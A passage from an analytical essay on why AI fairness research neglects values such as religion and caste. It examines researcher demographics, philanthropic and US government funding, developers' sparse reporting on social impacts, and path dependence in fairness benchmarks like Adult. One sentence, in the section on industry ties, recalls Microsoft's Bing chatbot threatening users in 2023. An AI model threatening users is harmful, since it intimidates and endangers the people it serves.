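Suppose 30% of papers by diverse teams and 10% of papers by other teams express moral values. If the method catches 60% of these papers but also wrongly flags 40% of the rest, the measured difference shrinks from 20 points to 20 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 4 points, which could easily go undetected in a modest sample. The study is therefore compatible with a large effect of diversity or with none.

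### Evidence from other sciences

Studies in other fields have found clearer links between who people are and what they study. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) analyzed the text of US biomedical patents from 1976 to 2010. Patents by all-female teams were 35% more likely than those by all-male teams to focus on women's health, and the difference held across decades and research areas. Koning writes in The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent* that the difference appears even within narrow areas, such as a single heart-rhythm disorder. It was only 12% for scientific papers, which are closer to the AI case than patents.

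Even a clear difference between groups may not change the field's total output much. If a group makes up a share w of researchers, and its members study a topic k times as often as everyone else, the total work on that topic is proportional to

1 + w × (k − 1).

If k = 1.35, raising women from 15% to 50% of inventors increases the total from 1.05 to 1.175, or by about 12%. Koning gives the same figure for how many more inventions would have focused on women if men and women had been equally represented. Those roughly 6,500 additional inventions could matter a great deal to patients. But effects of this size could not produce the fourfold gap between gender and religion in Ghosh and Wilson's sample of bias papers, let alone the 75-fold gap between gender and caste.

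A small group has limited effect on what a field studies, even if all its members study the same topic. Suppose Dalits made up 3% of bias researchers, roughly their share of the world's population, and wrote only about caste. In a sample of 189 papers, that would add about six papers on caste to the existing two, still far fewer than the 36 on religion. Caste would get more attention than that only if other researchers studied it too.

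*Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues, 2019) sorted 157,549 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health into 150 topics. Eight of these topics, typically about health disparities and work with patients, made up 37.5% of Black scientists' applications. Black scientists' applications succeeded less often than white scientists' (10.7% against 17.7%), and topic choice accounted for over 20% of that gap.

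Lauer, who had worked on that study, led a re-analysis, *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (Lauer, Doyle and colleagues, 2021). Half of Black scientists' first-time applications fell into 15 topics. Reviewers rated these topics about as well as others, but the applications more often went to institutes that funded a smaller share of what they received. Although identity strongly predicted which topics Black scientists chose, they submitted only 824 of the 24,416 applications on these topics, or 3.4%.

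Similar patterns appear across US science. Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues (2022), in *Intersectional inequalities in science*, estimated the race and gender of 1.6 million US first authors from their names. Black authors were overrepresented in work on racial discrimination, Latinx authors in work on immigrants, and women in work on gender-based violence and on pregnancy. White authors were spread more evenly across topics. Religion was one of the few social science topics where Black men and white men were both overrepresented. A change in the workforce that increases attention to one value therefore may not increase attention to another.

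Kozlowski and colleagues also estimated what US scientists would have published over 40 years if their race and gender had matched the 2010 census. There would have been 29% more articles on public health, 26% more on gender-based violence and 20% more on immigrants and minorities. They call the calculation coarse. It assumes that the additional scientists would have chosen the same topics as the few members of their groups who did become scientists, who may be unusual. Even if the estimates are right, these increases are again far smaller than the gaps in bias research.

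### Demographics, politics and training

Gender is the topic that bias researchers study most, even though the field is made up mostly of men. This suggests that researchers don't mainly study the problems of people like themselves. Women's larger presence in fairness research may partly explain the attention to gender, but they are still a minority of its leading authors, so many of the people writing about gender bias are probably men.

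Researchers' politics may explain what they study better than their demographics do. Liberal men can care about sexism without having experienced it, and Jakesch and colleagues' results on discrimination suggest that this is common. Politics might also explain why there is little work on piety and tradition, if researchers are more liberal and less religious than the public. But of the studies here, only the survey of practitioners provides evidence on politics, and none recorded AI researchers' religion. Religious people far outnumber Dalits, so a shortage of religious researchers could have a much greater effect on what the field studies.

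A laboratory could hire equal numbers of men and women from ten countries and still have hardly anyone who prays regularly or votes conservative. Recruiting by gender and nationality may therefore do little to increase research on religious practice.

Training is a third influence. In Jakesch and colleagues' survey, people familiar with research on users rated most values higher, while familiarity with machine learning made no significant difference. Disciplines also use different data. *WEIRD ICWSM* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) found that 37% of papers at a conference on social media research used only Western data, compared with 84% at FAccT. The true gap is probably smaller, because when a social media paper didn't report its users' countries, the team assumed that they matched the platform's users worldwide. A study of only Americans could therefore count as partly non-Western.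 Still, a researcher who works with social media posts has easier access to people in Indonesia or Brazil than one who works with the US census.

A discipline's standards can also keep out the questions that newcomers bring. Tao and Varshney expect mainstream machine-learning researchers either to push work on society out of their field or to accept personal experience as valid knowledge. If they push that work out, the field could recruit people from many backgrounds and still reward them only for the kind of paper it already publishes.

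### What a decisive study would look like

Researchers have mostly inferred people's backgrounds from names or employers, and nobody has measured the same AI researchers' backgrounds, values and topics together. A better study would survey doctoral students in fairness and safety before they choose a topic. It would ask about their gender, ethnicity, nationality, caste, religion, politics and training, and have them rank a list of values that includes piety, tradition, community and the welfare of animals. Several years later, people who had not seen the answers would read the students' papers and record which values and groups the papers cover. If backgrounds explain what researchers study, background should predict the rankings, and the rankings should predict the topics, even among students with similar advisers and funding.

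It would have to be large. Suppose 19% of one group's papers cover religion, as in Ghosh and Wilson's sample, and another group covers it 35% more often. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about

16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

papers from each group, where p is the average of the two rates (0.223) and d is the difference between them (0.0665). That comes to about 630 papers per group, more than three times Ghosh and Wilson's entire sample.

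An experiment could separate the effect of students' values from the effect of their circumstances. A funder could offer every student a ready-made dataset and a small grant, and decide by lottery whether the dataset covers gender, religion or caste. If most students write about whatever they receive, the supply of data and money matters more than who they are. If devout students turn down the gender data and collect their own on religion, their values matter too.

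## How funding and commercial incentives direct attention

Money reaches some research topics and not others. A funder can choose topics by offering grants for research on bioweapons and none for research on caste. It can also pay for the career of someone who already worries about bioweapons, who will then study them without being told to. Even when a willing researcher has a grant, a company can prevent the research by withholding the data it requires, such as the wages of the workers who label the company's training data.

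These three explanations make different predictions. If funders choose topics, the same researchers should change subject when the grants change. If funders choose people, individuals should keep their subjects, and the field should shift only as researchers join and leave. If the obstacle is data, outside researchers should study a topic whenever they can measure it themselves, but rarely when only the company has the data, regardless of who funds them.

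### What developers report and what outsiders find

The best evidence on withheld data comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a study of what developers publish about their models. The study covers 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 248 later sources, mostly academic papers and leaderboards (public rankings of models). Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders.

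Each report was scored on seven social impacts. It got 0 for an impact it omitted, 1 for a vague remark such as "we check for bias", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it. For environmental and financial costs, details of the hardware or resources used also counted towards the score.

Developers averaged 0.77 for the detail of their reporting, and outsiders averaged 2.64. The scoring method widens this gap, because a developer's report got a zero for every impact it left out, while an outside paper on bias got no zeros for the six impacts it didn't cover. The published quarterly figures give an average of 0.56 for developers' release reports alone, so the 0.77 probably includes the fuller results that some developers published later. Without the zeros, the release reports average about 1.7. Outsiders still give more detail,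 but much of the gap comes from impacts that developers didn't report on at all.

This table shows how often that happened. An outside result is one model tested by one source, so a paper that tests ten models counts as ten results.

| Social impact | Release reports with nothing on it | Outside results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
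| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Data and moderation labor | 92% | 0 |

Anyone with access to a chatbot can test whether it produces hate speech, but testing can't show how many people labeled its data or what they earned. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mention this labor. Reuel and colleagues found no outside source that supplies the missing information, but they limited their search for papers to peer-reviewed work, so a newspaper investigation of moderators' pay would not have counted.

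A comparison between developers supports the same explanation. Outsiders produced 101 results on sensitive content for Anthropic's models, which nobody can download, and none on their environmental costs. EleutherAI, a much smaller nonprofit, releases models that people can download and run on their own machines, which lets them measure the electricity the models use. Outsiders produced nine results on the environmental costs of those models.

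### Why reporting on environmental costs fell

Developers used to say more about the environment. Averaging Reuel and colleagues' quarterly scores by year gives these figures for release reports:

| Year | Models | Environmental costs | Bias and stereotypes | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
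| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Reuel and colleagues date the fall in environmental reporting to after the third quarter of 2023, but the largest drop in the yearly averages came earlier.

A low score could mean that an impact is hard to measure. Labor has scored close to zero in almost every quarter, so its scores can't show whether developers were unable or unwilling to report on it. But developers had already reported their environmental impacts, so they had workable methods for doing so. Unless this reporting became harder, they must have had less reason to do it or more reason to avoid it.

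Reporting carbon emissions may have become harder. To calculate emissions from electricity use, a developer needs to know where the electricity came from, and one person told Reuel and colleagues that some computing providers won't give the zip code of their data centers. This could explain a missing emissions figure but not a score of zero, because a developer knows which chips it used and could earn points just by describing its hardware.

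The mix of developers also changed. Academic developers averaged 1.50 for reporting on environmental costs and nonprofits 1.33, compared with 0.59 for companies. If companies released a larger share of the models after 2022, the overall average would fall even if no developer changed how it reported. Reuel and colleagues therefore also tracked individual developers and found that reporting declined at several of them. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one. The overall decline for bias is less certain, since the average rebounded to 1.09 in the last quarter.

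### What developers said about their reasons

In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

Concern about reputation helps explain why sensitive content gets the most attention. Business customers fear embarrassment, and one interviewee said that corporate risk management already covers toxic output, while bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputation. The same concern can also discourage reporting. An interviewee at a company called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that firms report nothing about it because they don't want to look bad.

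The person who listed the conditions for running evaluations also said that bias gets reasonable consideration but is not a priority, and that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate.

Some interviewees blamed difficulty instead. One said that bias depends heavily on context and that there are no evaluations for it. Outsiders had nevertheless produced 465 results on bias, so the interviewee can only have meant that the existing tests aren't good enough. Others mentioned a lack of staff and the time it takes to design new methods. Reuel and colleagues accept difficulty as the main explanation for the silence on privacy and labor. That seems too generous for labor, because although workers' well-being is hard to measure, a company can say how many people it hired and what it paid them, or at least what it paid the contractor.

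Ten interviews can reveal motives but are too few to show how common they are, and few people outside Europe and North America agreed to take part. Companies can also run tests without publishing the results, so a missing result doesn't prove that nobody ran the test.

### Who pays for safety research

Philanthropy has long paid for much of the safety research done outside companies, and most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization.

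Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives estimates for 13 funders:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
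| Seven others | about $32 million | about $138 million |

These add up to about $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, and Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54%. The totals are rough because some entries are guesses, some funders give money to one another, and the $409 million listed for Coefficient Giving in 2025 covers a wider set of grants than its own figure of $351 million.

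Governments and companies also fund AI safety research. The UK's Alignment Project, which Smart and colleagues put at £15 million, has grown to more than £27 million, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, a program called AI Forge offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents.

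The largest unknown is what AI companies spend in their own laboratories. Manifund's bulletin has no figures for this spending, which could be large enough to substantially change any estimate of where the money goes. The bulletin also doesn't cover fairness research, so it can't show how much more money one field gets than the other.

### Which topics the money goes to

Breakdowns of funding by topic are rare. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026) cites a forum analysis that found that Open Philanthropy granted $28 million for technical safety in 2024, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. The $28 million is a sixth of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for the same year. The larger figure also includes security and field-building, so the 68% may not hold for the rest.

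The Survival and Flourishing Fund, started by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, divided its main 2026 round into tracks. According to Manifund, the Freedom track received $31.2 million, the Main track $13.5 million and the Fairness track $8.0 million. The fund had expected its evaluators to give only $2–4 million through the Freedom track. The track names don't show what the recipients study, and a Fairness grant may not support research on bias.

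Calls for proposals show more clearly which topics funders choose. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, Coefficient Giving asks for projects that reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Its newer program for founders automatically filters out submissions on anything else. The AI Safety Fund, which the industry body Frontier Model Forum runs, asked for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. It gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Someone who wanted to study how chatbots treat Dalits, or whether they respect a religious fast, would have little reason to apply to any of these programs.

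Coefficient Giving also funds some work beyond catastrophic risks. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes Coefficient Giving's call for research and policy work on AI, health and well-being, with particular attention to low- and middle-income countries. The budget is $10–30 million, at most 3% of the $1 billion Coefficient Giving plans to spend on safety.

Donors also support values that rarely appear in lists of AI risks. Macroscopic makes grants on AI welfare and animal welfare, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a $2–4 million round for animal welfare in 2026. In *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) object to the prominence of AI welfare, arguing that fascination with the possible rights of machines influences research agendas and funding while people suffer from biased systems now. But a grant for AI welfare takes money from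 fairness research only if the donor would otherwise have funded fairness, and Macroscopic's record gives no reason to assume that. Karthikeyan and Boudourides say their argument does not depend on one cause displacing the other.

### Choosing people instead of topics

Some funders select researchers more than projects. The GTR AI Safety Fund, based in Berlin, says it backs people at any stage of their careers. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, many of them to individuals moving into AI safety or biosecurity.

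The judgment of a few grantmakers matters a great deal. Coefficient Giving finds most of its projects through its own research instead of open applications, and a typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, one of its staff writes that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If these grantmakers mostly know people who share their priorities, they will fund those priorities even when no call for proposals excludes others.

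None of this shows how much funding changes what people study. A grant for research on loss of control might lead someone to leave another subject, or it might let someone who already cared about the problem work on it full time. To find out, a funder could compare what applicants published before and after they narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant. If both groups went on to study the same things, the grants would mainly have affected who could afford to stay in the field.

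A foundation that pays only for work on catastrophic risks isn't neglecting other values, just as a breast cancer charity isn't neglecting other diseases. But a field that depends on such foundations may end up neglecting those values. A public agency with an equally narrow focus is harder to excuse because it spends everyone's money.

### The 2025 changes in American public funding

A recent change in US research funding comes close to an experiment. In January 2025, President Trump signed orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs, and federal agencies began screening research grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of academic computing research, cut more than 380 projects in the first wave. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* mentions a cut project on how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information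 and others on helping people spot deepfakes.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) had canceled or suspended 1,996 grants by January 2026. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* puts the combined total for NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2025 at more than 3,800 grants, which had about $3 billion left to spend. Scientific associations and a union sued over the NSF terminations, but a judge let more than $1 billion of cuts stand, according to The Guardian (2025). Most of these grants had nothing to do with AI, and the totals don't separately count those that concerned bias in AI systems.

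NSF said that under the new rules it would still support fairness research on protected characteristics, such as sex or race, when they are intrinsic to the research question and the work fits the agency's priorities. A study of whether a hiring program rejects women seems to meet the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on the priorities of whoever runs the agency.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes guidance that many companies follow, also changed its priorities in March 2025, when it revised its agreement with outside researchers who work with its AI Safety Institute. According to Smith (2025), NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of these researchers and told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". In the earlier version, it had encouraged them to look for discrimination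 in models' output.

In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. NIST says the revision is still in progress. The original version lists fairness, which includes managing harmful biases, as a characteristic of trustworthy AI.

Some safety work has returned since then, but fairness work is harder to find. In May 2026, NIST announced six task groups for its renamed AI consortium, including a restarted one on chemical and biological security. Another has "Bias Effects" in its name, but its description covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and vulnerability to attack. The description doesn't mention unequal treatment of groups of people. The task group aims to make language models reliable enough for intelligence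 analysts.

Britain made a similar choice in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer focus on bias or disinformation (Fortune, 2025).

### What has happened to research since

Fairness research is no longer growing rapidly, but it has not visibly shrunk. Shrestha and colleagues counted 145 papers in 2023, 154 in 2024 and 156 in 2025.

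That count could easily miss a real effect. Many papers from 2025 report work that began before the cuts. About half of the papers in the sample have a first author at an American institution, so a 10% fall in American output would have lowered the 2025 total by only about eight papers. Yearly totals of this size vary by about 12 (√156) from chance alone.

*Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) describes how NSF abruptly canceled two grants for GenderMag, a project on making software work equally well for people of different genders. Some researchers had to change direction to keep supporting their students. The paper also points to a decline in the broader field, where Google Scholar's count of related papers fell 10%, from about 36,700 in 2024 to about 33,000 in 2025. These totals are estimates, though, and Google Scholar keeps adding papers from recent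 years.

The most careful evidence comes from economics. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, studied a list of words, including "equity" and "women", that the press reported federal agencies were using to flag grants. Economists often post papers online before journals review them, so changes show up quickly. Rohner and colleagues gathered 28,081 such papers from January 2020 to June 2026 and divided American universities by how much of their research money came from the federal government. They then calculated

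effect = change at dependent universities − change at other universities.

Suppose the share of papers that use flagged words to discuss gender, race or the environment fell from 30% to 26% at dependent universities and from 30% to 28.5% elsewhere. The effect would be −4 − (−1.5) = −2.5 percentage points, the same size as the drop Rohner and colleagues found. The subtraction removes any trend that affected all American economists equally.

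The decline also appeared in papers that did not acknowledge federal money, which suggests that researchers avoided these topics partly out of caution and not only because they had lost grants. About half of the decline came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment, so the change went beyond wording. Rohner and colleagues also compared authors with their own earlier papers and found a similar drop of 2.7 points when they classified authors by where their co-authors worked. The same people changed what they wrote, which fits the idea that funders influence topics. This result is uncertain, because the drop was 1.2 points and could have been chance when Rohner and colleagues classified authors by their own university alone.

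The same comparison would work for fairness research, where preprints are also common, but it would have to account for changes in vocabulary. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) describes how NIH told staff in March 2025 to remove "DEI language" from awards that did not support DEI activities. The research continued under a different description. Counts based on searches for terms like "gender bias", as Roytburg and Miller's was, would show a decline if American authors merely wrote "performance differences" instead.

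### Researchers with ties to industry

Critics worried about company money long before these cuts. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared the technology industry's influence on AI research with the tobacco industry's influence on health research. According to Casper and colleagues, Abdalla and Abdalla found that a large majority of computer science professors had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money or an award from one. The measure is broad, since a single award years ago would count. Companies also produce a lot of research themselves. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023.

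These ties give companies an opportunity to influence research, but they don't show that anyone's conclusions changed. The comparison with tobacco is strongest where companies benefit from delay. Casper and colleagues examined an article by 17 researchers that urged governments to demand strong evidence before committing to strict AI policies. Five of the 17, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms, had ties to companies that were not disclosed in the article. A note added later said that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. The argument may still be right, but readers would want to know about its authors' ties to companies.

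Some researchers criticize the industry that pays them. Smart and colleagues fault alignment researchers for rarely saying whose values they mean, and quote the charge that such work often becomes "product development in disguise". Three of the paper's six authors work for Google or Google DeepMind. One of Reuel and colleagues' lead authors works at Hugging Face, whose own release reports averaged only 0.43 in their study.

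Such examples show that company funding doesn't always prevent criticism, but they don't show how many critical papers employees decided not to write or companies stopped before publication. Both of these studies also relied on documents that anyone could read. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had caused it. Outsiders could describe the threats, but only Microsoft's staff could have explained the technical and managerial decisions behind them.

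## How early benchmarks and easy measurement steer later research

Even among researchers who take no company money, many choose a test that earlier papers used. Their field may then keep studying the same topics long after the original reason for choosing them has gone. This is path dependence, in which an early choice persists because later work builds on it, whether or not the choice was a good one.

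The use of a benchmark is path dependent if researchers would not choose it again when starting from nothing. Popularity alone is not evidence of this, since the benchmark may be the best one available. Nobody can rerun the history of a field to check, but it is a sign of path dependence when researchers keep using a benchmark after they learn of serious flaws and after someone offers a better one. Another sign is that they give earlier use as their reason.

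Researchers have practical reasons to reuse an established dataset. Suppose someone has to show that a new method for making hiring programs fairer beats ten older ones. If all ten papers report results on the same dataset, the researcher can use it to compare the new method with them directly. Using a different dataset would mean running all ten methods again. The old dataset is also free, comes with working code, and is familiar to reviewers. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, describe how researchers reuse recognizable benchmarks to give their work legitimacy, even when a more specific one might suit the problem better.

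### Two equally good benchmarks

A simple model shows how much these incentives could affect which benchmarks researchers use. Two equally good benchmarks, A and B, start with one use each, and every new paper picks one with a probability equal to its share of past uses. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, after a model in which someone draws a colored ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same color.

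The first paper's choice is a coin toss. If it picks A, then A has two of the three uses, and the next paper picks A with probability 2/3. After two papers, the possibilities are:

both picked A: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

one picked each: (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/3

both picked B: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

Every possible split is equally likely for any other number of papers too. In the long run, A's share of use settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. There is therefore a 40% chance that one benchmark ends up with more than 80% of all use (20% for A and 20% for B), even though neither is better. If researchers ignored past use and chose by coin toss, both shares would end up close to 50%.

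A head start makes this much worse. If A already has five uses when B gets its first, the chance that B eventually has more than half of all use is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

Real researchers can notice flaws, and they often use several datasets in one paper. The model shows that a benchmark's large lead is weak evidence of its quality, but not that any particular benchmark won by luck.

### Concentration in machine learning

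Koch and colleagues measured how unevenly machine-learning researchers use datasets. They took their data from Papers With Code, an online catalog, and for this part of the study analyzed 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. With their correction for small samples, it is

G = average difference in use between two datasets ÷ (2 × average use).

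If four datasets have 70, 10, 10 and 10 uses, the average difference between two of them is 30 and the average use is 25, so the Gini coefficient is 30 ÷ (2 × 25) = 0.6. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.6. After adjusting for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

Researchers had alternatives. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use had been made for that task, but researchers borrowed datasets from other tasks 57.8% of the time. Across the catalog, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

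This is good evidence of concentration but weaker evidence of path dependence. The Gini coefficient also rises when people publish many new datasets that are each used only once or twice, even if the leading dataset becomes no more popular. Koch and colleagues point out that some concentration is healthy, because a field needs shared tests to compare results, and that few institutions can afford to build very large datasets. Their figures also stop in 2020 and cover machine learning in general.

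They found a weaker trend in language research, where the median task borrowed datasets only 27.4% of the time. Most current research on chatbot bias belongs to this area, so early datasets may influence research there less than in other parts of the field.

Some datasets remain in use even after they are withdrawn. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes one that was taken down in June 2019 after a report in the *Financial Times*. Copies remained free to download, and researchers kept using them in publications.

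A benchmark can also change what people regard as merit. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs used in an annual competition. In 2012 the only entry that used deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, had an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. Deep learning had already won four smaller computer vision competitions since May 2011, but those wins drew little attention. The ImageNet win drew more, partly because of the dataset's size. The 2010 version had about 1.46 million images, while the established competition had fewer than 20,000.

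Deep learning does especially well with a lot of data and computing power. Dotan and Milli argue that its success led researchers to judge other methods under the same conditions, which favored deep learning again. Those conditions also favor some values over others. Large datasets about people make privacy harder to protect, heavy computing uses more energy, and the cost of both gives rich companies an advantage.

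This philosophical argument rests on one case and doesn't show that deep learning succeeded only because of ImageNet. Deep learning's later success in many other areas suggests that researchers had backed a very good method. But even when a method deserves to win on accuracy, the field can pay too little attention to privacy or energy use because the benchmark didn't measure either.

### Three old fairness datasets

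Fairness research has its own standard datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, examined 558 fairness papers from 2014 to June 2021. The papers used more than 200 datasets, over 100 of them only once. These were the three most popular:

| Dataset | What it records | Papers | A known problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Americans in a 1994 census survey, and whether they earned over $50,000 | 118 | The income threshold is arbitrary |
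| COMPAS | Defendants in one Florida county, and whether they were arrested again | 81 | Arrests partly reflect policing |
| German Credit | Borrowers at a German bank in 1973–1975, and whether they repaid on time | 35 | The borrowers' sex cannot be recovered |

Together, the three datasets appear in at most 42% of the papers, a figure that assumes no paper used more than one of them. They are much more common in some areas. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), which covers methods for training a shared model without pooling everyone's data, found that 33 of 48 works used Adult.

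The Adult dataset is prominent in fairness research largely because researchers adopted it early. Two researchers prepared it in 1996 as a general test for machine learning. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that a fairness paper first used it in 2009, partly because it had columns for sex, race and age. A popular 2013 paper used it again, and software toolkits for fairness research later offered it as a standard example. Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used it by 2021.

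The Adult dataset's flaws are serious enough to mislead people. In 1994, $50,000 was a high income, more than about 89% of women and 88% of Black people earned. A model that predicts "under $50,000" for every woman is therefore right about 89% of the time without learning anything about women's incomes. Ding and colleagues trained a standard model on Adult that was 92.7% accurate for women and 91.4% for Black people, but only 85% overall. Someone who knew only these figures might conclude that such models work best for disadvantaged groups.

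Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from the original survey so that they could move the income threshold. Making the predictions fair reduced accuracy much more when the threshold was near $25,000, close to the median income, than when it was near $50,000. Hundreds of papers had therefore tested the trade-off between fairness and accuracy at a threshold where fairness appeared to require an unusually small loss of accuracy.

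In the German Credit dataset, one code covers both women who are or have been married and single men, so nobody can tell the two groups apart. A correction appeared in 2019, but Fabris and colleagues found that researchers kept extracting "sex" from the dataset and testing for bias against women.

Some researchers openly cite earlier use as a reason for choosing these datasets. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) chose German Credit for its realistic task, its manageable number of columns, and its rank as the third most used dataset in a survey by Fabris and colleagues. That survey had warned about the dataset, but it still contributed to its further use. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) describes five datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, as well established and needing no further cleaning, although Fabris and colleagues had warned that the usual preparation of COMPAS is not enough. Such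 problems are easy to overlook when a toolkit supplies the data ready to use.

The choice of dataset affects which methods look good. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested seven popular ways to reduce bias, plus a model with no correction, on 136 combinations of datasets and sensitive attributes in *Bias Begins with Data*. They repeated each test five times, which gave 5,440 trained models. No method was consistently best, and the rankings changed considerably from one dataset to another, so a method that performs best on the Adult dataset may not perform best on others.

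### The attempt to retire Adult

Ding and colleagues wanted to replace Adult as well as criticize it. They used a newer, much larger census survey to create five prediction tasks, on income, public health insurance, moving house, employment and commuting time. The data cover every US state for five years. The team also released free software for loading the data, which removed one practical reason to keep using Adult.

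The urn model gives a sense of what they were up against. Suppose Adult has 300 uses and its replacement has one. If papers choose in proportion to past use, the replacement's expected share is 1 in 301. Now suppose the replacement is so much better that each of its past uses counts double. Its use then grows at twice Adult's percentage rate, so each time Adult's total doubles, the replacement's quadruples. They draw level when

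300 × 2ᵏ = 4ᵏ,

where k is the number of doublings. That happens after about eight, when each dataset has roughly 90,000 uses. Better quality wins eventually, but far too late to help anyone.

In practice, researchers have taken up the new census data meant to replace Adult, but they still use Adult too. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) calls the new data an improved version of Adult but includes Adult "for parity with prior work". *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) also used both, along with COMPAS and a corrected version of German Credit. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found Adult in 48 studies, more than any other dataset. Surveys like this cover earlier work, so they may miss a recent change, but *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) still used only Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset.

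Other recent papers rely mainly on the new data. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) used 120 tasks from the newer census survey for its main evaluation, plus 12 from Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) used 36 datasets from FairGround, a free collection that Simson and colleagues built to make varied testing easier. Eight of the 36 are versions of the three older datasets, which reduces the variety, but the paper doesn't depend on any single dataset.

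These examples don't show what share of researchers has switched. To find out, someone would have to repeat Fabris and colleagues' count for papers published since 2021. Adding new datasets to the old ones is still progress, since readers can see whether a result holds on both. It also fits path dependence well, because researchers who know that the newer data are better still spend effort running the old test.

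The replacement also shares some of Adult's features. Its main income task kept the $50,000 threshold so that it could replace Adult, although Ding and colleagues also offer other thresholds. All five tasks include age, race and sex, but researchers cannot use the census data to study caste. The survey does include disability, which could help disabled people, a group that fairness researchers have studied less. FairGround broadens the choice of subjects, but nearly 60% of its datasets come from the United States.

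### What this explains about gender and religion

Old datasets probably explain part of why gender gets more attention than religion. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* defined six tests from its three datasets, and all six concerned sex, race or age. A researcher who starts with those datasets can't study religious discrimination, even if they care about it.

Differences in the size of the gap fit this explanation. Gender led religion by about 30 to 1 in Chen and colleagues' survey of fairness testing, but by only about 4 to 1 in Ghosh and Wilson's sample, which includes much more work on language, where researchers can write new test sentences about any group. The two surveys differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

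But a fourfold gap remains even where researchers can write their own tests, and the Adult dataset can't directly explain it. Early papers on gender bias may have had a similar effect by giving later researchers methods and word lists to reuse, but none of the counts here measures the size of that effect.

### Reusing "helpful, honest and harmless"

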